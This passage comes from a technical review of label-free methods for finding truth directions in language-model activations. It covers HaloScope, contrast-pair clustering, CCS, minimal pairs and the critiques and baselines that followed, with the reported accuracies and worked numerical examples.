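However, the method did use some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled validation answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. They also set aside a quarter of TruthfulQA for testing, which left about 513 unlabelled answers, or roughly five for every labelled one. A hundred labels may be enough to build a detector directly. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified TruthfulQA answers by whether their activations were closer to the average for correct or for incorrect answers. On GPT-2, a small and old model,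 this had an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. These answers came from the dataset and not from the model, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Du and colleagues.

### Later tests of HaloScope

*Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) reported similarly high scores for HaloScope with the newer model Qwen2.5-7B, 0.79 on TruthfulQA and 0.82 on TriviaQA. Its scores for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on both datasets are identical to those of Du and colleagues, so they may not come from an independent test.

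Two larger comparisons found much lower scores. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. HaloScope scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on five of the datasets and 0.67 on HaluBench, which covers questions from several subjects. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on answers from four newer models, and HaloScope averaged 0.57 to 0.61 on question answering. The table compares these results with those of labelled probes. The labelled probe is SAPLMA in every row except the one for Du and colleagues.

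| Test | Model | Data | HaloScope AUROC | Labelled probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* | Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | TruthfulQA | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | HaluBench | 0.67 | 0.91 |
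| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Question-answering average | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Question-answering average | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Some of the low scores are weaker evidence against the original method than others. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaloScope as measuring how badly the top directions reconstruct an activation, which is the part of the activation outside those directions, whereas Du and colleagues score the part along them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also mention a rerun with corrected official code. Four of their datasets, including TruthfulQA, contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which violates the assumption that false answers are rare. This balance cannot fully explain the low scores, because HaloScope also scored about 0.5 on their two unbalanced datasets.

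The results of Li and colleagues are harder to dismiss, since they used answers that the models themselves had written. They may have lowered HaloScope's scores by averaging the activations over all the words in an answer, while Du and colleagues used only those for the last word. But perplexity, a much simpler measure based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, beat HaloScope on question answering for all four models, with averages of 0.67 to 0.76.

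Cho and colleagues suggest a reason HaloScope might perform poorly. Labelled probes detected correctness well within each dataset, but the direction they used differed between datasets. A probe trained on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, and its direction was almost at right angles to the one for a fourth. A method without labels must therefore find a new direction for each source of questions. Across their 11 models, label-free features of the activations scored 0.51 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.80 to 0.97 for labelled probes. They did not compare HaloScope with their probes.

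### What these detectors may be tracking

HaloScope's score measures how unusual an answer is, and answers can be unusual for many reasons besides being false. An uncommon topic, a refusal to answer or a very long reply could put an activation far from the centre. The neural network in step 5 then learns to recognise whatever the high-scoring answers have in common.

Answer length is a strong candidate. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several other label-free detectors, though not HaloScope, on answers from a Llama and a Mistral model. One of them, EigenScore, has the model answer a question several times and measures how much the activations vary. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The average length of the sampled answers alone detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore.

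How researchers grade answers can hide this problem. Many studies count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, which penalizes long answers even when they are right. This makes detectors that respond to length look better than they are. On one set of questions, EigenScore's AUROC for the Mistral model was 0.87 with word-overlap labels but 0.67 with labels from another language model, which agreed much better with human judgements. Du and colleagues graded answers with a learned measure of similarity to a reference answer, and reported similar results with word overlap. Their scores could be inflated in the same way, but nobody has shown that they are.

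Differences in wording can also make detection look easier than it is. On HaluEval, a dataset that supplies a correct and an invented answer to each question, Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached an AUROC of 0.98 by comparing the answers' text, without a language model's activations. The same text-only control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than HaloScope's 0.67.

Uncertainty is another competing feature. MIND, which trains a detector on activations without human labels, had average scores of 0.75 to 0.78 on question answering in tests by Li and colleagues, nearly as good as the labelled probe. This is the best evidence here that label-free detection can be useful. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own version, which took its training targets from how uncertain the model was about its next word, scored only 0.48 to 0.53 on five datasets. A detector trained on those targets learns to recognise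 uncertainty, so it should miss falsehoods that a model states confidently. Cho and colleagues found that uncertainty measures taken from a model's outputs performed poorly on TruthfulQA for this reason, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64.

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) describes a label-free detector that uses activations from the model's attempt to verify a statement. This addresses the worry that a model may read a statement without judging whether it is true. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the detector's average accuracy was 3.2 to 10.2 percentage points higher than that of the best other unsupervised method on three collections of statements. However, the activations may reflect the verdict the model is about to give, in which case the detector would share the model's mistakes.

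Other researchers have combined unlabelled answers with some labelled ones. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) builds on HaloScope's setting and adds as few as 32 labelled examples to guide the training. The detector in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) learns a compact summary of the activations without labels, then uses labelled hallucinations to train a small classifier on that summary. In that design, PCA-like methods only have to preserve the information about truth, because the classifier learns to find it from the labels.

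## Clustering the differences between paired statements

Clustering single statements often fails because topic, length and wording vary more than truth does. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed removing this variation before clustering. They gave a model the same question with each of two opposite answers, and clustered the differences between its activations for the two answers.

### What subtraction removes

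One contrast pair might be "Is Tokyo in Japan? Yes" and "Is Tokyo in Japan? No". The two texts have the same topic, length and wording up to the last word. They differ in that last word and in whether they are true. If these influences simply add up, the activations are

"Yes" activation = c + a + st

"No" activation = c − a − st

where c is the shared content, a is the answer-word vector and t is the truth vector. The number s is 1 when "Yes" is the right answer and −1 when "No" is. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 2a + 2st. The shared content has cancelled, and topic and length have gone with it.

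The answer-word part, 2a, is the same for every pair. If "Yes" is right for half the pairs, the truth parts cancel in the average difference, leaving only 2a. Subtracting that average from every difference leaves 2t where "Yes" is right and −2t where "No" is right.

The table adds a number for the answer word to the earlier example with invented activations. The first number represents the topic (3 for cities, −3 for Spanish words), the second the answer word (2 for "Yes", −2 for "No") and the third truth (1 or −1).

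| Question | "Yes" activation | "No" activation | Difference | After removing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Tokyo in Japan? | (3, 2, 1) | (3, −2, −1) | (0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Is Chicago in Canada? | (3, 2, −1) | (3, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Does "gato" mean "cat"? | (−3, 2, 1) | (−3, −2, −1) | (0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Does "gato" mean "dog"? | (−3, 2, −1) | (−3, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |

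PCA on the single activations would have returned topic as the top component. Subtracting the activations within each pair leaves truth as the only thing that varies, and doesn't require knowing the topics.

Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, do the same for "No", and then take the differences. This gives the same result as taking the differences first and then subtracting their average.

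Clustering the differences only works if the right answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". If it is always "Yes", the answer word and truth change together, and subtracting the average difference removes both. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using proposed solutions to school maths problems followed by "True" or "False". When every solution in the training set was correct, paired-difference methods did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did as well as with a balanced set or better, which the additive account does not predict. One possible explanation is that some mistakes are easier for the model to detect than others. The truth part of the difference would then vary in size, and subtracting its average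 would leave some of it behind.

Balance matters in practice because the cases people most want to catch are often rare. Canavan and colleagues also tried to separate safe from malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, no unlabelled method had an AUROC above 0.75.

The additive account also assumes that the influences don't interact. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) shows how a feature shared by both statements in a pair can survive subtraction if the model also represents its combination with the answer word. Suppose the answer-word number is 2 or −2 for cities, as before, but 5 or −5 for Spanish words. The differences are then 4 for cities and 10 for Spanish words. Subtracting their average, 7, leaves −3 and 3, while truth contributes only −2 and 2. The top component would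 therefore separate the pairs by topic again, even though the direct effect of topic cancelled.

### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method finds the top principal component of the differences and splits the pairs by whether their scores on it are above or below zero. It depends on truth producing more variation than anything else that remains after subtraction.

Burns and colleagues point out a weakness in using variance. A network could store a feature in larger numbers and scale them down again in the next layer without changing its output, so the amount of variation along a direction is partly arbitrary. Their second method, which they call bimodal salience search, looks instead for a direction along which the scores form two humps. It minimises

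(variance of the scores below zero + variance of the scores above zero) / variance of all the scores.

Suppose four pairs score −2.2, −1.8, 1.8 and 2.2 along one direction, and −3, −1, 1 and 3 along another. The total variance is 4.04 along the first and 5 along the second, so PCA selects the second. The first has two tight groups, each with a variance of 0.04, so its ratio is 0.08/4.04, or about 0.02. The second has a ratio of 2/5, or 0.4, so the two-humped search selects the first. No formula gives the best direction, so the search starts from 20 random directions, improves each one step by step, and keeps the one with the lowest ratio.

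The third method, CCS, trains a probe on the activations after the averages have been removed. The probe projects an activation onto a direction, adds a constant, and converts the result z into a number between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Call the two scores for a pair p⁺ and p⁻. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over all pairs. The first term rewards consistency. A claim and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 1, so p⁺ should equal 1 − p⁻. The second term rewards confidence, because it is small only when at least one of the scores is near 0.

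For scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. For scores of 0.4 and 0.4, the terms are (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.20. A loss of 0.20 is the lowest possible when both members of a pair get the same score, so the probe can only get a lower loss by giving them different scores.

A useless probe can minimise either term of the CCS loss by itself. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25, and one that always outputs 0 has a confidence term of 0 but a consistency term of 1. The total is zero only when one statement in the pair scores 1 and the other scores 0. Swapping scores of 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05, so CCS cannot choose the sign either.

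Removing the averages is essential for CCS because otherwise a probe that only detected the word "Yes" could score one statement in every pair close to 1 and the other close to 0, and so have almost no loss without using truth.

To classify a new pair, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85. Pairs with an average above 0.5 go in one group. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) showed in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, which happens exactly when the projection of the difference between the two activations is positive. CCS therefore sorts pairs by their differences, as the other two methods do, but it chooses the direction differently.

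This means CCS can succeed even if true and false statements do not form separate groups, because a true completion only has to score higher than its own partner. Fry and colleagues plotted activations from the model T5-base for yes-or-no questions and found that the CCS boundary did not cleanly separate the true completions from the false ones. Someone who wants to check a single claim must therefore turn it into a pair and run the model on both versions.

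The scores are also unreliable as probabilities. Fry and colleagues applied CCS to the same questions in UnifiedQA, which has an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. With activations from the decoder, accuracy was 97.8 per cent even though most scores were close to 0.5. The scores from the encoder's activations were much further from 0.5, which would suggest greater confidence, but their accuracy was only 52.3 per cent.

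### How much of CCS is logic

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by the logic of truth, which few other features were likely to share. But the loss may owe more to salience than this suggests. Let X and Y be the two members' projections onto a direction, with averages of zero. Laurito and colleagues expand the variance of their difference as

average of (X − Y)² = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY.

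The first two terms on the right are large when both projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the total when the projections have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Because the top component maximises this variance, finding it already optimises for roughly the same two properties as CCS.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the confidence and consistency terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7B. They used five datasets on which CCS worked well, and slightly modified the confidence term. Average accuracies were 87 to 100 per cent with the full loss, 81 to 100 per cent with only the confidence term, and 60 to 70 per cent with only the consistency term. They also found that the confidence term pulled the probe towards directions along which the activations varied most.

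The consistency term can be small simply because activations hardly vary along a direction, which puts every score near 0.5 and makes every pair add up to about 1. The confidence term excludes such directions by favouring salient ones, along which activations vary more. High accuracy from CCS is therefore largely evidence that truth, or something correlated with it, is salient in the differences. It is much weaker evidence that the probe identified truth from the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

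### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested the three methods on six models and ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, yes-or-no questions and common-sense problems. "True" therefore often meant that a completion gave the right classification, such as calling an enthusiastic review "positive", rather than that it stated a fact about the world. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, except one with 500, and the right answers were balanced. The researchers worded each task in about nine ways, and used 60 per cent of the examples for training and the rest for testing.

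They compared the methods with calibrated zero-shot answering, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, after adjusting the threshold so that each answer is picked half the time. The labelled probe shows roughly how much information about the right answer a simple classifier could extract. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | Top component | Two-humped search | CCS | Labelled probe |
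|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 65.3 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

Averaged over five models, CCS beat the models' own zero-shot answers by 4 percentage points without using labels to train the probe. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of a task, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers. These results leave out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

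These results made label-free separation look promising, but CCS still scored 12.5 points below the labelled probe. Burns and colleagues also used whichever sign choice gave the higher accuracy on each test set, which favoured the unlabelled methods. The three unlabelled methods scored too close together to rank. In a later comparison by Fry and colleagues, covering three models and five datasets, the top component scored 73.1 per cent and CCS 71.1 per cent, reversing their earlier order.

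The GPT-J result is especially relevant to current models because GPT-J was the only one of the six with the design that most language models now use, which processes text from left to right and predicts the next word. CCS reached 61.7 per cent on it, while a labelled probe reached 78.1 per cent. Fry and colleagues got a similar result on GPT-Neo, another model of this design. CCS reached 55.1 per cent, the top component 57.4 per cent and a labelled probe 75.8 per cent. In both models, the activations contained much more information about the right answers than the unlabelled methods recovered.

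### Transfer between tasks

A direction that works on one dataset may reflect a quirk of that dataset, such as which of the two answers is more often right. Burns and colleagues therefore trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others. On most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on that dataset, even when the answers changed from "positive" and "negative" to "yes" and "no". A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the 71.2 per cent for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

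Transfer between tasks is good evidence against explanations that apply to only one task. A probe that responded to the word "positive", for example, would not work on questions about news topics. But transfer can't rule out another feature common to all the tasks. Every dataset offered a question and two candidate answers, so a direction for "the answer this model would predict here" could transfer as well as one for truth. Burns and colleagues also recalculated the average activations for each new dataset, so the direction did not transfer entirely by itself. This recalculation needs examples from the new task, though not labels.

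Burns and colleagues found some evidence that CCS was not just recovering the model's output. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put the answer in the middle of the text, in a sentence introducing the review. The model's output at the end of the text should then reveal little about the answer. CCS still classified Amazon reviews with 93.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.6 per cent for a method based on the output. This shows, for review sentiment only, that CCS can find information that the output does not clearly express. Burns and colleagues also gave models a misleading introduction full of wrong answers, and the average accuracy of CCS did not fall.

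### Tests on newer models

Schouten and Bloem found that the top component's accuracy depends heavily on which activation the researcher uses. At the answer word in Llama-2-7B, it matched CCS on several datasets, with accuracies of 99 per cent for cities, 100 per cent for comparisons of numbers and 94 per cent for Amazon reviews. One token later, at the full stop, its accuracy on these three datasets fell to 51, 56 and 53 per cent, while CCS stayed at 98, 92 and 93 per cent.

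The information about truth was still present, but it was no longer in the top component. The second component classified pairs about cities with 97 per cent accuracy and pairs from Amazon reviews with 92 per cent. For comparisons of numbers, the fourth component reached 94 per cent. Without labels, a researcher would not know which of the top five components to use. CCS did better here because its loss also penalises variation that the two members of a pair share.

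Neither method worked on COPA, a set of questions that each describe an event and offer two possible causes or effects. The paired completions pick one or the other. CCS had a median accuracy of 55 per cent at the answer word, and the top component had 54 per cent. Schouten and Bloem found that the strongest direction from their own variant of CCS followed sentiment. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", "His guests went hungry" was at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The two choices differed in pleasantness as well as correctness, so subtracting their activations could not remove sentiment. The second direction classified the pairs with 70 per cent accuracy, so truth was probably present but less salient.

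In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared simple unsupervised techniques to find out why Internal Coherence Maximization, the output-based method of Wen and colleagues, had worked so well. They used Llama 3.1 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and most of their tests used the models' outputs instead of activations. They took the gap in performance between answering with no examples and answering with many correctly labelled ones, and measured how much of it each technique closed. Giving the models examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap. Reusing a model's own predictions as examples, after making them logically consistent, closed 83 to 100 per cent.

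In a smaller comparison of probes, CCS often performed very similarly to a labelled probe, as did another unlabelled probe based on how well the labels predict one another. In hindsight, Shrivastava and colleagues thought it made sense that the two unlabelled probes performed alike, because both look for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin. But they were surprised by how well this worked on these datasets. CCS therefore seems to work much better on these newer models than on GPT-J, at least on some datasets.

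This result is less impressive because random labels also work. They carry no information about which answers are right, so much of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of task it faces. A high score on these datasets may only mean that the right answer is easy to elicit. Shrivastava and colleagues also describe their conditions as idealised. The training sets were roughly balanced, every example had an objective answer, and no common feature was more salient than truth. Canavan and colleagues then removed these conditions one at a time and found that no technique was reliable.

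### True and false sentences that differ by one word

Pairs can also be made without "Yes" and "No". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses minimal pairs, which are two affirmative statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The differing word changes from pair to pair, so there is no constant "Yes" or "No" vector to remove.

Vicidomini subtracted the activations within each pair and found the main direction of the differences with a variant of PCA that does not remove the average. The order of subtraction doesn't affect this direction, because swapping the sentences turns a difference of (1, 2) into (−1, −2), which lies on the same line through zero. The method therefore requires one sentence in each pair to be true and the other false, but it doesn't require knowing which is which. Vicidomini used labels afterwards to choose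 the direction's sign and grade the result.

This test scored each statement individually, unlike CCS, and its AUROC compares true and false statements from different pairs as well as from the same pair. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on statements that were not used to find the direction.

| Statements | Number of pairs | Main direction of the differences (AUROC) | Labelled probe (AUROC) |
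|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Picking the best of 29 layers could have produced the first result by luck, so Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within pairs and repeated the whole procedure 200 times. The average AUROC was 0.588, and no run reached 0.938.

The drop from familiar facts to CounterFact is partly due to the model's failure to recall many CounterFact facts. When Vicidomini gave it 200 CounterFact prompts, it completed only 32 per cent correctly. Failed recall cannot explain the much larger drop on the mixed set, because the labelled probe did almost as well there as on CounterFact. The activations still contained information about truth, but it no longer lay mainly along one direction that the method could find. Taking the difference between paired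 statements removes their shared topic, but the truth vector can still differ between kinds of fact.

The groups also overlapped too much to form distinct clusters. Vicidomini plotted CounterFact statements along the first three directions and found that the centres of the true and false groups were close together compared with the spread of the points. The statements formed a gradient from mostly false to mostly true, with no gap that an algorithm could use to divide them.

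### The full-stop control

If the activation comes from the last word, "star" and "planet" will produce different activations simply because they are different words. Vicidomini therefore ended every sentence with the same full stop and used its activation. Before the first layer, this activation is the same in both sentences, so the AUROC must be 0.5. Any difference in later layers must come from information the model has moved there from earlier words.

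Without the full stop, the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 before the first layer, slightly above chance, even though the models had not yet processed the sentences. The average gap between the labelled probe and the main direction also shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Had the full stop not been used as a control, truth would have seemed to lie almost entirely along one direction, when part of that pattern came from the identity of the last word.

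The control removes the direct effect of the last word, but not everything the model computes from it. At the full stop, the model could still represent how surprising "planet" was after "The Sun is a", or how often "Sun" and "planet" occur together. A difference there shows that the model has processed the sentence, but not necessarily that it represents whether the sentence is true.

Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact test on 14 small models. The main direction had an AUROC between 0.616 and 0.876, and the labelled probe scored higher on every model, from 0.644 to 0.903. Vicidomini argues that, within a family of related models, the gap between the two narrows as factual knowledge increases. The figures support this only loosely. The standard version of Gemma-2-2B completed 36 per cent of the prompts correctly and had a gap of 0.098, while the version trained to follow instructions completed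 34 per cent and had a gap of 0.007. In the Granite family, the model with more factual knowledge also had the slightly larger gap.

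## What the pairs, the baselines and the remaining labels contribute

Paired-difference methods search for a direction without using truth labels, but people still write the pairs, choose the data and the layer, and decide which of the two groups to call "true". Any of these steps can supply information about truth that then seems to have come from the algorithm.

### How much of the work the pairs do

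In the 2022 results of Burns and colleagues, the top component of the differences was on average only about one percentage point less accurate than CCS. This simpler method achieved 95 per cent of CCS's improvement over the 50 per cent expected from guessing. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) similarly concluded that the pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance, and that the consistency term in its loss may not be very important. The similar results are not surprising, because the top component already favours confident, opposite scores.

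The method can find properties other than truth, because whoever writes the pairs largely determines what PCA will find. Burns and colleagues compare the method with 2016 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one word's embedding from the other's, and ran PCA on the differences. One direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and it sorted words by gender. Pairs that differ mainly in truth should likewise produce a truth direction, if the model represents one.

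The choice of algorithm matters for some activations. On three datasets, the top component failed at the full stop but CCS succeeded. Schouten and Bloem found a simple rule that also succeeds on these datasets. The rule keeps only one term of the variance of the differences, −2 × the average of XY, where X and Y are the projections of a pair's two members. This term is large when X and Y have opposite signs.

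Suppose two pairs project to (10, 7) and (−10, −7) along one direction, and to (1, −1) and (−1, 1) along another. The differences within the pairs have a variance of 9 along the first direction and 4 along the second, so PCA selects the first, even though the members of each pair are on the same side of zero. Schouten and Bloem's rule gives −140 for the first direction and 2 for the second, so it selects the second. Using activations at the full stop, the rule reached 93 per cent accuracy on comparisons of numbers, 99 per cent on cities and 93 per cent on Amazon reviews, about the same as CCS.

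This rule can also show, without labels, that the pairs differ in more than one feature. If they differ in only one, one direction should show much stronger opposition than the rest, as it did for Amazon reviews. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, no single direction stood out as clearly. CCS was also unreliable on SNLI, where its accuracy at the answer word ranged from 49 to 90 per cent across 30 random starting points. Even when one direction is much stronger than the rest, it could represent something other than truth.

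### Untrained probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. In CCS's favour, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS was finding something the datasets had in common.

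The original accuracies also look less impressive when compared with those of untrained probes. Roger tested probes with random directions and no training, and they averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. The average would be 50 per cent if the sign were also random, because a random direction is as likely to rank pairs backwards as forwards. But Roger followed the original procedure, which reverses a probe's answers if its accuracy on the test set is below 50 per cent.

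Choosing the better sign in this reversal raises pure guessing only to about 52 per cent, not 75. Most of the original test sets contained 400 items, so the accuracy of guesses has a standard deviation of 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points, on those sets. Its average distance from 50 per cent is about 0.8 times that, or 2 points. The rest of the random probes' success must come from the activations.

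A simple model shows how salient truth might have to be. Suppose truth lies along one direction and the remaining variation is random noise spread evenly over thousands of others. If truth accounts for a share v of the variation in the differences, random directions with the better sign have an average accuracy of

1/2 + arctan(√(v/(1 − v)))/π.

This gives 60 per cent when v is one tenth and 75 per cent when v is one half. Real activations are less tidy, but the calculation shows that a direction chosen blindly can do well when pairing has removed most of the other variation.

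In the comments on Roger's post, Burns also took the result as evidence that accurate directions are salient, but doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Burns noted that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five. CCS clearly does better than a random direction, but comparing it with 50 per cent exaggerates what its training contributes. Burns agreed that future work should use the random-direction baseline, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* used it as a lower baseline.

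The random baseline also helps explain why CCS needs so little data. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes did well after training on a single unlabelled pair, although the results varied greatly between datasets. If many directions already work, a single pair may be enough to find one.

### One truth-like feature or many

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by running it repeatedly, each time requiring a new direction at right angles to all the previous ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For a probe trained on all the UnifiedQA datasets, excluding the first direction reduced accuracy from 92 to 91 per cent. Roger concluded that models have many truth-like features, and that identifying the one that matches a model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, equivalent to 20 yes-or-no choices.

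Burns doubted that these directions represented different features. When two groups of points are far apart in a space with many dimensions, many boundaries can separate them. In a small example from the comments, every true statement lies at (1, 1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, −1). Any one of the three coordinates is enough to classify every statement correctly, and all three give the same answers. Deleting the first leaves the other two as good as before. Choosing between these directions would never change an answer, so it would require no extra information.

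Accuracy alone cannot settle this disagreement, because two probes that are each right on 91 per cent of questions might make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 18 per cent. The relevant evidence is how the 20 probes classify questions on which truth and some other feature differ.

Roger then calculated the average activation for true statements and for false ones, and removed the part of every activation that lay along the line between the two averages. In the small example, that line runs from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1), and removing the part along it leaves every statement at (0, 0, 0). The accuracy of both CCS and the labelled probe fell to about 50 per cent. Burns thought this suggested that the model had only one truth-like feature in any sense that mattered.

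Commenters objected that this result may reflect linear algebra more than language models. With any data, the removal gives the true and false groups the same average, so any linear score also has the same average in both groups. Roger agreed that the fall to 50 per cent isn't specific to neural networks, but noted that it isn't guaranteed either. A few extreme points can shift an average while most points stay on the correct side of a boundary, so some classifiers still work after the removal. The fall is therefore only weak evidence about how many features the model has.

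The experiment also needed labels to calculate the averages. Burns suggested avoiding this by using CCS to divide the statements into two groups, then using the line between the averages of those groups. This might find a better direction than CCS does, but it would repeat any mistake CCS had made about what the groups represent.

### Inconsistent scores on new pairs

If CCS had found a feature with the logical properties of truth, it should give confident, opposite scores to the two statements in a pair it had not seen. Roger found that it often did not. The loss on test pairs was sometimes above 0.2, which a probe could get by scoring every statement 0.4. Burns confirmed that the original paper's plot of neatly separated scores showed training pairs.

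On test pairs, the probe often rated both the "Yes" and the "No" completion as true, or both as false. Its answer could still be right, because the answer depends only on which score is higher. For example, if the probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.99 and "No" a score of 0.9, it selects "Yes", even though the consistency term is (0.99 − 0.1)² = 0.79 and the confidence term is 0.9² = 0.81, for a total loss of 1.6.

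Burns replied that the split between training and test data matters less for an unlabelled method, since the training set can always include the questions someone wants answered. He thought of CCS as a clustering method and cared mostly about the accuracy of the groups. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a detector, but it gives less support to the claim that logical consistency led the probe to truth, because a probe can be consistent on its training pairs, inconsistent on new ones and still accurate. Roger recommended more training data or stronger limits on how closely the probe can fit that data.

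### Where labels return

None of these methods uses labels in the search itself, but experimenters used them elsewhere. The table compares three sets of experiments.

| Step | Burns and colleagues | Canavan and colleagues, maths problems | Vicidomini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the pairs | Topic questions always offered the right topic and a wrong one | Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution | One sentence in each pair had to be true and the other false |
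| Balancing the answers | Used equal numbers of each right answer | Varied the balance deliberately | No balancing needed |
| Choosing the layer | Used the last layer by default | Used the layer where CCS did best on unmodified problems | Used the layer with the best results on labelled training pairs |
| Choosing the sign | Took the higher accuracy on the test set | Took the higher AUROC | Used labelled training pairs |

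A question such as "Is Tokyo in Japan?" can be turned into a pair without knowing the answer. Other tasks are harder to convert. One of the datasets used by Burns and colleagues, AG News, sorts news articles into four topics. For each article, they took the correct topic and a random wrong one as the two candidate answers, so exactly one of them was always right. Without labels, they could only have picked two topics at random, and both would have been wrong half the time. In DBpedia, which has 14 categories, both would have been wrong six times out of seven. A method that assumes one answer in every pair is true could not work properly on such pairs. (Asking separately whether each topic fits would avoid this, but it would make "No" the right answer most of the time.)

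The layer matters because truth may be salient in one layer and not in another. Roger added short endings to the text, such as "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:", and found that they made CCS much less accurate at the last layer of GPT-J. The endings did not affect a labelled probe at the same layer, so the information was still there. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer holds mostly information used to predict the next word, which the added ending changes. Someone with no labels would have had two groupings, one from each layer, and would have needed another way to choose between them.

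The choice of wording can also depend on labels. Burns and colleagues averaged their main results over all the wordings of each task. But for their tests with few pairs, they trained on the wording for which the model's own answers were most accurate, and finding that wording requires labels.

Some choices of this kind can be made without knowing the correct answers. For models with both an encoder and a decoder, Burns and colleagues generally used whichever part gave the lower CCS loss. They also ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. These rules only help if directions with a lower loss tend to be more accurate.

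### Why the order within a pair does not matter

Vicidomini proves that the main direction of the differences is the same whichever member of each pair someone calls true. Let d₁ to dₙ be the differences, each calculated as the "true" activation minus the "false" one. The proof takes two lines:

The main direction is the line along the unit vector v that maximizes (v · d₁)² + … + (v · dₙ)².

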